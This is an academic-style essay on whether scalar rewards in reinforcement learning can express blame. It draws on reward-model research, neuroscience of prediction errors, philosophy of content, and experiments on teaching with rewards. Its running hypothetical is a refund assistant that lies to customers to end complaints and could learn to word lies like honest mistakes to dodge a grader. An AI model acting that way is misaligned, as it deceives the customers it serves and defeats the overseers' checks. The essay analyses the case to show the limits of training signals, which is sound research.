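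In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained a model on questions drawn from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The model answered without seeing the source passage. A judge, which saw the passage and a rubric with five to ten criteria, gave each answer a score on each criterion, a total and a brief justification. The program then turned the scores into a single number for a GRPO update. Bhattarai and colleagues write that the optimiser "receives only a scalar reward". Two answers with the same total would have had the same effect, whatever the judge had written about them.

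Writing the explanation first may still lead the judge to a better score, and a developer can read it to learn why the score was low, or give it to the learner as text, as Song and colleagues did with their written feedback. Bhattarai and colleagues also argue that adding up separate criteria averages out some of the judge's random errors. But an explanation may be wrong even when the score is right. In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), university graduates checked the rationales and verdicts that language models gave for steps in mathematical solutions, and accepted a step only if both were reasonable. They accepted 66.8 per cent of the steps judged by GPT-4o and 72.6 per cent of those judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models.

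### A reward for what the agent caused

A grader's reasons can also take the form of a calculation. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, imagines a camper who can light a fire at a safe site or at an unsafe one that is easier to reach. A fire at the unsafe site burns the forest down, but a pyromaniac will burn it down anyway. Safe camping earns 10, unsafe camping earns 20 and the loss of the forest costs 100. An ordinary learner therefore gets −90 for camping safely and −80 for camping unsafely, so it camps unsafely.

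Herlau's program works out who caused the fire before it sets the reward. It uses a causal model, a diagram of how the camper's choice and the pyromaniac's act each lead to fire. Roughly, an act counts as a cause if there is some contingency, such as the pyromaniac staying at home, in which the forest would have survived without that act. The program then asks how far each cause was under the camper's control. If T is the expected time until the cause occurs given what the camper did, and T⁺ is the longest expected time that the camper could have secured, the degree of blame is:

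B = 1 − T / T⁺

The penalty is 100 times the largest B among the causes of the fire. In Herlau's simulation, B was about 0.99 for the unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's act. Unsafe camping therefore earns about 20 − 99 = −79 and safe camping about 10 − 0.2 = 9.8, so the learner camps safely.

This reward function uses a distinction that matters to blame, between harm the agent caused and harm that merely happened around it. If the shop had sent the refund and the bank had lost it, a causal reward would not penalize the assistant for the delay. But the learner receives only a number, −79 or 9.8, with the causal analysis already multiplied into it. The designer also has to supply the diagram.

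Herlau calls this view of blame "quite rudimentary" and leaves intent to future work. A camper who wanted the forest to burn gets the same penalty as one who only wanted a shorter walk. Because the penalty applies only if there is a fire, Scanlon's reckless driver who hits nobody would get none. All three false refund replies leave the customer waiting, so they would get the same penalty. Herlau notes that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner have formally defined intention, and a reward function could use their definition if the designer had evidence of the assistant's aims.

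### Inside the reward model

A reward model may represent distinctions that its score does not show. Developers often build one by taking a language model and replacing its last layer, which predicts words, with a layer that outputs a number. The new layer typically computes a weighted sum of the thousands of numbers that make up the network's state just before it, and very different states can produce the same sum. A network could in principle represent one reply as dishonest and another as mistaken and still score them equally.

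There is some indirect evidence that reward models hold such distinctions. Pala and colleagues kept the word-predicting layer, so their network could output the type of error as well as a score for the step. Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward models detected a disagreement between raters that nobody had labelled. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may come close to the meaning of many evaluative concepts by imitating human writing, and note that these models often use evaluative adjectives in the right contexts. A reward model built from a language model might therefore start out with some of the meaning of "dishonest".

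None of these findings comes from looking inside a reward model. Fitting a reward model to raters' choices trains it to use the concept of dishonesty only where that helps predict those choices. If raters see two replies and no records, distinguishing a lie from a misreading doesn't help. Even where a reward model does use the concept, the learner gets only the weighted sum. The concept would still matter because it would make the scores track dishonesty from case to case, including kinds of lie that no rater had seen.

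### Lies and mistakes over thousands of replies

This suggests the best defence of rewards, which is that the reward function as a whole can express the difference between a lie and a mistake. One number can't, but a single word on its own expresses little either. If the function gives honest mistakes −1 and lies −10 over thousands of varied cases, it sorts conduct much as a competent speaker does with the word "dishonest". A learner that receives enough of these scores might become less likely to lie, and not just less likely to mention refunds.

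The defence assumes that the grader can tell the cases apart. Suppose two assistants each answer 2,000 customers whose refunds have not gone out. Half of the customers have a clear record, and half have a confusing one that lists a refund on another order. The first assistant is honest but misreads 1 per cent of the clear records and 20 per cent of the confusing ones, so it gives 210 false replies. The second reads every record correctly but lies to 30 per cent of customers to end the exchange, so it gives 600 false replies.

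A grader that sees only the words gets the same false sentence 810 times. The single score that best fits the designer's penalties is their average, about −7.7. The honest assistant therefore receives nearly eight times the intended penalty for each mistake, and more cases would not change that. If the liar tended to use certain phrases, the grader could penalise those, but then the liar would learn to write like someone who had made a mistake.

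Now let the grader see the record that the assistant had read.

| Record | False replies from the honest assistant | False replies from the liar | Share of false replies that are lies | Best-fitting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10 | 300 | 97% | −9.7 |
| Confusing | 200 | 300 | 60% | −6.4 |

The grader now penalises false replies more heavily when the record was clear. The defence is partly right, because the pattern of penalties across cases has begun to reflect the difference in motive, although no single score does. But the gap is small. The average penalty for a false reply is 6.6 for the honest assistant and 8.1 for the liar, whereas the designer wanted 1 and 10. The liar can also reduce its penalties by lying only to customers with confusing records.

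A grader needs to see what the assistant saw. Bhattarai and colleagues used a judge that had a passage the model never saw, which is enough to determine whether an answer is true but not whether the model should have known better. Similarly, a grader with the bank's own log but not the assistant's record would give every false reply the same score.

More evidence would make the two assistants easier to tell apart. The honest one sometimes also tells customers that no refund has gone out when one has, which the liar has no motive to do. A grader that looked at hundreds of replies from one assistant together could probably tell whether it was honest. If the grader then gave the whole batch one score, the update would apply that score to true and false replies alike. If it instead scored each reply in light of the whole batch, it could set penalties close to −1 and −10, and the function would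 distinguish lies from mistakes as the defence requires.

Even then, in ordinary reinforcement learning an assistant is scored only on its own replies. The honest assistant would get −1 for each misreading but never −10, because it never lies. The grader's rule would distinguish mistakes from lies, but that distinction would not affect this assistant's training. The liar would get only −10s. Only an assistant that both misread records and lied would get the two penalties that the defence relies on.

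## Reward prediction errors in the brain and what they represent

Animal brains appear to compute a quantity much like the reward prediction error in reinforcement learning, although nobody chose the rewards that animals learn from. Philosophers disagree about whether this quantity represents anything. If it does, a training penalty, such as −10 for a lie, might have content that doesn't depend on what its designer meant by it.

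The quantity is the reward prediction error, and its usual symbol is δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The reward prediction error is δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward just received, V(s) is the learner's estimate of the total reward it will get from state s onwards, V(s′) is the estimate for the next state, and γ is a discount factor that slightly reduces V(s′). The learner adds a fraction of δ to V(s), which raises the estimate when things go better than it estimated and lowers it when they go worse.

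A learner that uses this formula can revise its estimates before the final outcome. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, gives the example of a weather forecast. If Monday's forecast gives Saturday a 90 per cent chance of rain and Tuesday's gives it 60 per cent, the learner lowers Monday's estimate on Tuesday.

### Juice and dopamine

*Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, a 2014 post on the blog Common Currencies, describes how Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. The monkeys had learned to expect a squirt of fruit juice about a second after a signal, such as a flash of light. Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and V is 1 while the monkey waits for juice after the light and 0 at other times.

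| Event | r | γV(s′) | V(s) | δ | What the neurons did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice comes without a light | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Fired more |
| Light comes on | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.9 | Fired more |
| Juice comes after the light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No response |
| Juice fails to come after the light | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Fired less |

If dopamine only recorded reward or pleasure, the neurons would have responded to the juice after the light and ignored the light itself. Starkweather and Uchida list experiments in rats and mice that also support the prediction-error interpretation. They add that an older theory of learning, the Rescorla-Wagner model, doesn't track time within a trial and so can't explain why the neurons go quiet at the moment the juice should have come.

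Dopamine activity doesn't match reward prediction errors perfectly. Some studies of rats and humans suggest that dopamine also responds to surprises that have nothing to do with value, so dopamine neurons may carry more than a single number. According to Diederen and Fletcher (2020), in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, the brain computes the value these neurons respond to by combining a reward's attributes, such as its type. A monkey's dopamine activity could therefore drop by the same amount after too little juice as after juice it disliked.

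### An error about an estimate

Shea (2012) argues that the prediction error is a metarepresentation, meaning a representation of another representation's content. Common Currencies explains the idea with a price tag. The remark that a dot-matrix printer produced the tag is about the tag but not its content, whereas the remark that the price is lower than last week is about the content. Shea's test is whether the conditions for a signal to be correct involve the content of another representation. The prediction error passes because an error of −1 is correct only if the stored estimate was 1 higher than the feedback.

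Shea attributes two contents to the reward prediction error signal. Its indicative content, which can be true or false, is that the stored estimate differs from the current feedback by a specific amount. Its imperative content is an instruction to revise the estimate up or down in proportion to that difference. The animal doesn't need a concept of an estimate for the signal to have either content.

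Suppose the refund assistant estimated that its false reply would receive a reward of 0.3, and it received −1. On Shea's account, the error of −1.3 represents the estimate as 1.3 too high. The direction and degree of the error apply only to the estimate, and the only standard involved is whether the estimate matched the reward. If the assistant had already estimated −1 and lied anyway, the error would be 0 and the learner would have nothing to revise. But a person who lies fully expecting punishment is no less to blame for having predicted it correctly.

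Shea's argument also requires a learner that stores an estimate. Under GRPO, the group's average score exists only in the training program, so the model holds no estimate that the advantage could be about. Other methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. Shea's argument fits these methods better, but the estimate belongs to the critic, which developers normally discard after training.

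### A command, an evaluation or only a cause

In *The informational profile of valence*, Martínez and Barlassina defend a different interpretation, that pleasant and unpleasant experiences have commands as their content. On their view, the smell of rotten fish means something closer to "Less of this!" than to "This fish is bad." A person can obey or ignore a command, but it can't be true or false. An exhausted marathon runner gets such a command and keeps running. Martínez and Barlassina's main opponent is Peter Carruthers, who thinks these experiences represent things as good or bad for the organism's fitness.

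Martínez and Barlassina's test compares how much a mental state indicates about the world with how much it indicates about behaviour. In a 1976 study by Mower, whether people found a temperature pleasant depended on how warm their own bodies were. A high pleasantness rating therefore indicates little about the temperature of the body or of what it feels, but it is a good guide to whether the person will seek more of the same. Carruthers could answer that the rating tracks whether the two temperatures are a healthy combination. Martínez and Barlassina object that this groups unrelated conditions, a cold body in the heat and a hot body in the cold. The objection seems weak, because both conditions bring the body back towards its normal temperature.

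Their theory is about feelings, but the same test applies to δ. A learner that expected 1 and got 0 has the same error, −1, as one that expected 5 and got 4, so the error indicates little about the reward itself. It does determine exactly how the estimate is revised, which favours the command view. Shea could reply that the signal is about the gap between the estimate and the reward, and that it measures this perfectly.

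If a reward signal is a command, it is less like blame than Shea's account implies. A command can have a direction and a strength, but it doesn't describe what the assistant did or why, whereas blame, on Hieronymi's account, centres on a judgement that can be true. Some commands include a standard, such as "Don't tell customers false things about their money", but "Less of this!" is as ambiguous as a single score for a whole reply.

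Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, disagrees with Shea for another reason. She builds on Brian Skyrms's theory that a signal's content lies in how it changes probabilities. If fire and rain are equally likely and smoke raises the chance of fire to 0.9, the smoke's content includes the rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Critics object that an organism needs to know how likely fire is now and has no use for the size of the change. Figdor thinks this objection is misguided. She distinguishes prediction errors from representations and treats them as internal evaluations that a system uses to adjust, with their own purpose and standards. But an evaluation in her sense measures how far off a prediction was, so it adds nothing to the error's direction and degree.

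On an even more deflationary view, the signal has no content. *Does metacognition necessarily involve metarepresentation?* argues that a system can monitor its own feedback by quantitative cues without representing its own representations. Similarly, one could say that δ is a difference between two quantities that changes a third, as the water level in a cistern moves the float that shuts the valve. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defends talk of content by arguing that a purely neural account can list the causes of behaviour without making clear why that neural activity leads to that behaviour. This defence is stronger for a monkey's brain than for a training program, since a developer can read every step of the program's arithmetic. If the deflationary view is right about training, a penalty can change conduct but conveys nothing, not even direction.

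### Reward as desire

Some philosophers attribute more to reward because they identify it with desire. As Haas reports, Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly hold that to desire something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that makes it a reward, and to be averse to it is to represent it in a way that makes it a punishment. They compare this with the discovery that water is H₂O. On this theory, strong desires move people strongly because they produce powerful reward signals.

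Haas thinks the theory is too narrow because it covers only what people want for its own sake. Someone who wants coffee also wants to grind the beans, even though only drinking the coffee is rewarding. In her theory, to desire something is to attribute either reward or expected value to it through unconscious processes.

These theories come closest to describing the fault in the assistant's reasons. Resentment concerns what the offender cared about, and these theories explain caring in terms of reward. The lying assistant's fault would be that it found ending the complaint rewarding and did not find deceiving the customer aversive enough to stop. That is a real criticism in terms of reward, but it describes the assistant's own rewards, which a penalty of −10 doesn't express.

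The penalty also isn't the assistant's own aversion. Haas points out that machine learning researchers design the reward and supply it from outside, whereas an animal has to work out for itself how rewarding a taste or an embrace is.

### The same machinery in people

A defender of rewards can reply that human disapproval may depend on signals that carry just as little information. *Learning under social versus nonsocial uncertainty*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, found that prediction errors about people and about other things both involve the striatum and the anterior cingulate cortex, and that no region was more likely to be active for errors about people. The preprint *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* proposes that emotions arise when outcomes are better or worse than expected. If so, the customer's resentment may begin with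 a signal no richer than δ, even though she resents a lie.

On this reply, the thick part of her disapproval, which makes it a response to dishonesty in particular, comes from her other representations, including her beliefs about what the assistant knew and her concept of lying. Shea, Krug and Tobler, in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, similarly link conceptual representations to goal-directed decisions rather than habits. A language model has learned a great deal about lying from text, so perhaps it too could supply the thick part.

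Imaging studies can't show that two signals in one region do the same job, but the reply doesn't depend on that. It shows that a scalar signal can be part of a response that also includes a description of the wrong. This doesn't explain how the two are connected. A person who hears "you lied to her" gets the description together with the sting and can see that the sting is about the lie. In ordinary training the assistant never reads its penalty, so it can't connect the penalty to its concept of lying. A learner that read rewards as messages, as people sometimes do, could try to work out the description.

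### Two talks on reward and agency

Two philosophers at the University of Michigan gave talks in 2026 that bear on what a penalty could mean to a learner. De Font-Reaulx's talk, *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), starts from the idea that reward in standard reinforcement learning is both the simple signal that updates the learner's estimates and what the learner ultimately tries to get. If reward in people is an innate response to things like food, sex and injury, then science and love are only means to those responses, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that triggers them.

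Some researchers therefore locate reward in the achievement of acquired goals, such as truth, fairness or the well-being of one's children. This would suit a moral critic, because a learner that had acquired honesty as a goal would count its own lie as a failure. De Font-Reaulx rejects the view because people presumably acquire goals by learning, and learning already needs something to aim at, which the goals were meant to provide. He also thinks that a goal like proving the Goldbach conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, plays a very different role in the mind from calories.

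One proposal is that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and pursues, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. On this view, someone who wants a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories has revised the estimate without any new reward. If pressing a button triggered the reward signal directly, the signal would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion.

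On this view, a penalty can be mistaken in the way an accusation can, and a learner could discount a grader's false alarm. Rewards could also support quite specific conclusions, since the learner in de Font-Reaulx's formal model assigns probabilities to hypotheses about basic value. After a penalty for a lie, it can't tell whether falsehood or deceit is bad. If a false statement based on an honest misreading then goes unpenalised, deceit becomes the better explanation. The hypotheses contain the thick content, and the rewards only select among them. Rewards could not decide between the two shop owners' reasons for objecting to lies if both reasons predicted the same penalties. The model also differs from a policy-gradient update, which doesn't weigh hypotheses.

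Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, doubts that blame is appropriate for reinforcement learners. His example is an agent whose reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. It may choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but if its estimates are accurate and it makes no errors, it will choose cheese. Learning can't change this, because the reward function determines what counts as an improvement. An agent with a bad reward function therefore can't knowingly and competently do good, and Sripada concludes that it isn't truly responsible for what it does.

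Sripada considers several ways an agent might escape the limits of a fixed reward function. Randomness only makes the agent less predictable, and a higher-order reward function that chose among lower ones would itself be fixed. An agent that aimed to do whatever morality requires could reason about morality, but moral conclusions would not move an agent that started with the aim of doing whatever its selfish interests require. Sripada also argues that experience would not correct a bad reward function, even though evidence can correct a Bayesian's initial beliefs, because those beliefs correspond to the agent's value estimates, which do change. The reward function corresponds to the rule that scores beliefs for accuracy, which doesn't change. The basic value in de Font-Reaulx's agents never changes either, so the same argument may apply to them.

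If Sripada is right, a penalty can steer the assistant but can't be blame it deserves. He thinks the same is true of people if they are reinforcement learners, though he considers it an open empirical question whether they are. His argument avoids the usual premises about determinism, but it rests on the intuition that an agent with fixed aims isn't responsible for acting on them. Someone who follows Hieronymi could answer that an agent whose aims gave the customer no weight showed disregard for her, wherever the aims came from.

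Language models also differ from the agent that wants cheese. Their reward function is part of the training program, the trainer can replace it between runs, and the finished model may not aim at reward at all. But replacing the function gives the model no reason to think its earlier conduct was wrong. Telling someone who lied to a customer that the customer was entitled to the truth does give him a reason, which he can dispute.

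## People who trained a virtual dog with rewards

A learner can also take a reward as a hint about what somebody wants. A two-year-old who gets candy for using the toilet might conclude that the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that using it must be right because his parents gave him candy for it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) give this example in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They asked which conclusion people intend the learner to draw when rewarding or punishing. If it is the second, rewards between people work partly as messages, unlike the number in a policy-gradient update.

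In the experiments, people trained a cartoon dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog had to walk from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right in four steps, going up the left side and across the top. The other four tiles were a garden it had to stay out of. After each step, the participant could give the dog a mild shock (−1), a scolding (−0.5), nothing (0), praise (+0.5), a few treats (+1) or anything in between.

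### Two learners and one biscuit

Ho and colleagues compared two model learners. The first maximises its total discounted reward, like the program that rode the simulated bicycle in circles.

The second assumes that a teacher has a particular policy in mind, written π*, and tries to work out which one. It starts with a probability for every policy that the teacher might want, and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

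P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) · P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, π*) · P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) · …

Here h is the history so far, and f₀ is the feedback that the teacher gave when the learner took act a₀ in state s₀. P(π*) is the probability, before any feedback, that π* is the policy the teacher wants. Each other factor is the probability that a teacher who wanted π* would have given the feedback seen at one step. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner rescales the results to add up to one. In the simplest version, a teacher rewards steps that match π* and punishes the rest.

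On the second tile of the path, for example, the dog can go up, back down, or right into the garden. Suppose it thinks each move is equally likely to be the one the teacher wants, and assumes she gives the appropriate feedback nine times out of ten. If it goes up and gets a treat, the probability that "up" is correct rises from 33 per cent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 82 per cent. A second treat for the same move raises it to 98 per cent. If it instead goes into the garden and gets a shock, the probability that this move is correct falls to 5 per cent, and "up" and "down" each rise to 47 per cent.

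This learner treats the size of a reward as the strength of the evidence about whether a step was correct. A treat may be stronger evidence than praise, but it isn't worth more. A designer who set −10 for a betrayal of trust and −1 for a slip would convey only that she was more certain the betrayal was wrong.

The two learners behave alike when there is only one lever to press, but not when the rewards for individual steps form a positive reward cycle, a loop that gives a net reward each time the learner completes it. If a teacher rewards every correct step and punishes every wrong one, the second learner understands what to do, but the first may never reach the house because it gets more reward by walking in circles. Ho and colleagues therefore looked for such loops in people's feedback.

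### Loops that paid

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each judged 24 steps, one for every possible move on the grid. A dog of a different colour took each step, so participants had seen no earlier behaviour from it. Participants also said whether a dog would prefer some mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing at all, and 25 of them thought it would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises. The researchers could therefore count a longer loop as a net reward only when the participant's own answers implied that the dog would enjoy it.

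By this test, 36 of the 39 participants produced at least one positive reward cycle. In the largest cycle, the dog follows the path for three steps, turns down into the garden, crosses it and returns to where it started, collecting an average of +1.20 per lap.

The scale may have mixed incentives, typically a biscuit, with messages, typically "Good dog!" In a follow-up with 80 people, half used a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half a purely verbal one. Almost the same number in each group produced a loop with net positive reward, 36 of 40 with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one.

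Participants meant different things by a reward, however. Fifteen of the 39 followed the second model's pattern, rewarding correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house, and punished it for stepping into the garden. Most of them had said beforehand that the dog should reach the house, so they had not misunderstood the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or assumed that the dog could already tell path from garden. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups.

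The second kind of teaching comes closer to stating a standard, because one rule about where a dog may walk covers many steps. But a dog praised for walking back towards the start can't tell whether it is going the right way or is just on permitted ground, unless it knows which kind of teacher it has or has seen enough of her feedback to guess.

### Teachers who kept rewarding

People might use rewards as signals at first and then withdraw them once the dog has learned the route. Ho and colleagues tested this with a dog that improved from day to day whatever the participant did. It walked the route perfectly on the sixth and seventh days, then performed the six-step loop on the eighth. The loop still earned an average of +0.67 from 37 participants, all of whom believed they had trained the dog fairly well. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the loop earned +0.19, which was not reliably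 different from zero, though correct steps along the path still earned about +0.4. This evidence is less clear than that of the first experiment, because the lower reward for the loop could come from people removing an incentive or from people seeing little need to repeat a message to a dog that had gone straight home for a week.

The third set of experiments used programs that actually learned from the feedback. In each of three versions, 180 people trained one of six programs for ten game days. Four programs maximised reward, and two inferred the teacher's aim. Participants taught all six to keep to the path, but generally only the two that inferred an aim learned to go into the house. The better a program was at maximising reward, the harder it was to train. The other four walked up and down the path earning praise. Participants saw this but did not cut the rewards for intermediate steps.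 In the first version, they gave slightly more to the programs that planned ahead, which exploited those rewards best.

All six programs learned the task from a simulated teacher that rewarded only arrival at the house and punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path, so the task itself was not the problem.

This doesn't show that people intend their rewards as messages. Randløv and Alstrøm meant their bicycle rewards as incentives and accidentally created a loop that the learner could repeat for more reward. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that people who understand reinforcement learning often make this mistake. Some participants may also have meant to give incentives and done it badly. They persisted while the dog paced up and down, which counts against this explanation, though people do persist with incentives that fail. The experiments better support the more modest claim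 that the rewards people naturally give will teach a whole task only to a learner who interprets them.

One of the three versions replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had been playing in the mud. Participants had to get him to the bathroom along the wooden floor without letting him step on the white carpet, which was harder to clean. The map was unchanged, with the carpet in place of the garden, and the results were much the same. The teachers knew that the garden was forbidden because he dog would trample the flowers, and the carpet because Alex would leave mud on it. The programs received only numbers, so a program that got the same feedback in both versions would have learned to walk in the same places.

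Even that conclusion depended on a program's starting assumptions. One of the two programs that inferred an aim started with all 2,592 possible policies equally likely. The other included only the 398 that would make sense if every tile were good, bad or neutral in itself. Because of that assumption, it at first treated praise on the path as evidence that path tiles were good places to be. It usually inferred the route in the end, but participants had less success with it in the first version.

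### Punishments that do no harm

Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, provided that it communicates something. In some situations, participants systematically preferred harmless punishments. They also looked for the message in a punishment, and expected an offender to learn more when the message was easier to infer. These findings are about what people expect punishment to achieve, which may differ from what it does achieve. In training, by contrast, a harmless punishment corresponds to a reward of 0, which changes nothing under the basic policy-gradient rule.

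The recipient's interpretation can matter more than the punisher's intention. Mott and Solomon (2025) compared punishments aimed at an act with punishments aimed at the person. When recipients mistook one kind for the other, people based their predictions of the recipients' future behaviour on that mistaken belief and on what they thought the recipients had learned. Praise can be just as ambiguous. Ho and colleagues describe older studies in which learners took praise as a good sign if the teacher did not know their ability, and as a bad one if she did. Presumably, praise for easy work from someone who knows you well suggests that she expects little of you.

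People who punish often want to be understood, too. In experiments on revenge that Ho and colleagues cite, participants who had punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender signalled that he had understood the punishment as a message. This fits Wallace's view that the pressure of blame is part of a process of acknowledgement and amends, whereas a training update includes no step for acknowledgement.

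When a punishment comes without an explanation, observers seem to supply a likely one. In *Crime Because Punishment*, Bregant, Caruso and Shaw (2019) ran four experiments with 890 participants in all and found that people treat punishment as a signal that the act was harmful. "Harmful" is a little more specific than "wrong", since an act can be wrong without doing harm, but the punishment itself doesn't specify harm. Someone who saw the refund assistant punished for a lie that the shop corrected within a minute might conclude that the lie had cost the customer money, when the objection was to the deceit.

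### One punishment and several lessons

The learner in the dog experiments assumes its teacher means well. Observers of real punishments have to judge the punisher as well as the act. The parents in Haifa may have done so when the fine led them to decide the manager was lenient. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, measured both judgements together, using stories about invented societies in which an authority catches someone doing something unfamiliar. In one story, Paji finds Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated how wrong daxing was, and how just, biased and selfish Paji was, before and after learning what Paji did.

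In the first study, with 358 participants, people who saw an act punished rated it about 0.65 points more wrong on a seven-point scale than people who considered the same act unpunished. The effect was about twice as large, 1.28 points, when the story said that the authority cared about justice but gave no information about the act. A harsh punishment then raised ratings by another 0.6 points compared with a mild one, so in these conditions people do learn how wrong an act is from the size of the penalty. The effect of punishment was almost half as large when the story described the authority as not particularly concerned with justice.

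Participants' beliefs about the act also changed what they learned about the authority. Those who already thought the act was wrong rated an authority who punished it 2.2 points higher on commitment to justice than one who did nothing, while those who thought it harmless rated the punishing authority about 1.5 points lower.

Radkani and colleagues explain these results with a model of how observers reason. The observer assumes that the authority weighs the harm to the person punished, the cost or benefit to itself, and whether the punishment is in proportion to the wrong. Bayes' rule then runs backwards from the punishment to the combination of wrongness and motives that would best explain it:

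P(wrongness, motives | punishment) ∝ P(punishment | wrongness, motives) · P(wrongness, motives)

A simplified example shows how this leads observers to different conclusions. A just authority punishes a wrong act harshly with probability 0.8 and a harmless act with probability 0.1, while a biased authority punishes either act harshly with probability 0.6. Three observers with different starting beliefs watch an authority punish daxing harshly four times.

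| Observer's starting view | Daxing is wrong: before | After four punishments | Authority is just: before | After four punishments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks daxing is wrong | 90% | 97% | 50% | 74% |
| Trusts the authority | 50% | 97% | 90% | 93% |
| Thinks daxing is harmless | 10% | 32% | 50% | 24% |

The first two observers end up equally sure that daxing is wrong. Both think the authority is probably just, though the second is more confident of this. The third saw the same four punishments and reasoned by the same rule, but she still doubts that daxing is wrong and now distrusts the authority, about which she had no opinion before.

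The researchers found this pattern in people. Two groups of 50 to 60 participants, one that thought daxing was wrong and one that trusted the authority, no longer differed significantly after four harsh punishments. A third group, which had learned that daxing was harmless, ended up rating it two points less wrong than the first group did, and the authority 1.7 points less just, although neither group had begun with information about the authority's motives. In MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), Rebecca Saxe, who led the research, gives the example of a toddler sent to timeout for biting a sibling. If biting seemed reasonable to the child during the squabble, the punishment may seem unfair and the lesson is lost.

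Who punishes matters for the same reason. In a second study with 535 participants, people learned more about the act when the punishment came from an ally of the offender than from a competitor, because an ally has less reason to punish unless the act is wrong. In a third study with 361 participants, authorities who punished at their own expense seemed less selfish than those who profited from punishing. People who punish may anticipate this. In *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022) discuss an experiment in which people became less willing to punish a stranger's unfairness when offered a small payment for doing it. They attribute this to reluctance to look selfish.

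The main model's settings were fitted only to the first study and then used to predict how people's views of wrongness changed in the other two. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the real changes, compared with about 0.70 for simpler models that assume a fixed link between harshness and wrongness. All the participants were English-speaking adults in the United States who read about imaginary places and reported their beliefs without having to act on them.

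The word "daxing" has no meaning. Participants who trusted the authority became convinced that the act was quite wrong without learning what it was, let alone what was wrong with it. Had the punished act been a false reply about a refund, they could have supplied a reason from what they already knew about money and lying. Bayes' rule shows why the punishment can't supply one. Take two reasons that an authority might have for punishing, R₁ and R₂:

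P(R₁ | punishment) / P(R₂ | punishment) = [P(punishment | R₁) / P(punishment | R₂)] · [P(R₁) / P(R₂)]

If both reasons would lead to the same punishment, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. An observer may start out thinking that concern for customers is four times as likely as fear of lawsuits to be the reason a shop punishes lies. A hundred punishments that both reasons explain equally well won't change those odds.

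### Machines that treat rewards as evidence

Computer scientists had tried training machines with human rewards well before the dog experiments. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, report that these machines often unlearned earlier behavior or picked up habits that their trainers didn't notice. One fix was to have the machine maximize only its next reward. This prevents loops but also stops the machine from applying what it has learned to later steps. In 2013 and 2014, two groups instead built learners that treat human feedback as a signal of which act was correct, and people found these easier to teach.

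*Social is special* also suggests why people might learn this way. A toddler keeps trying to open a box because her mother smiles at the effort, and she goes on trying after her mother leaves. A learner that wanted only the smiles would soon stop. A language model also keeps its trained habits once the rewards end, but this is weak evidence that it treated the rewards as advice, because its weights normally stay fixed after training.

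Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies the idea to a whole reward function. The learner treats the function its designer wrote as evidence about the one she really wants. It assumes that the written function produces good conduct in the situations she had in mind, and infers which true goals would have led her to write it. In their example, a designer writes rewards for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, without considering lava. An ordinary learner may drive straight over lava. The inverse learner is uncertain about the true reward for lava, and goes round it if its designers have made it cautious.

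Suppose the shop's designer has only refund questions in mind and gives +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. A customer then asks for another customer's address. Under this rule, giving the correct address earns +1. A learner using inverse reward design would reason that the designer would have written the same rule for refund questions whether or not they cared about privacy. The rule therefore gives no evidence about privacy, and a cautious learner would decline or ask. The reward function can convey more this way, but only because the learner assumes that somebody wrote it for a purpose. The learner still couldn't tell apart two reasons that would have led the designer to write the same rule.

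Later work extended the approach. COACH, a method also from 2017, was based on the finding that people's feedback depends on how well the learner is already doing, so it treats praise as a comparison with the learner's current conduct. In 2020, Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan described comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and even written reward functions as choices people make based on what they want, so a machine can infer their aims from those choices.

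The usual way of training chat assistants uses part of this idea. Developers fit a reward model by treating each rater's choice as evidence of what the rater values. But the Bradley-Terry formula assumes only that raters tend to pick the reply they value more, and it does not represent their motives. Developers then usually keep one best-fitting score for each reply instead of a set of hypotheses about what the raters wanted. The ranges of scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues used are a partial exception.

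The assistant does not take part in this inference, because the policy-gradient update contains no estimate of what the trainer meant. When a checker supplies the rewards, as in much GRPO training, there is no reward model either. An assistant could infer its trainer's purpose in text it writes while answering, but the update would still only make that text more or less likely.

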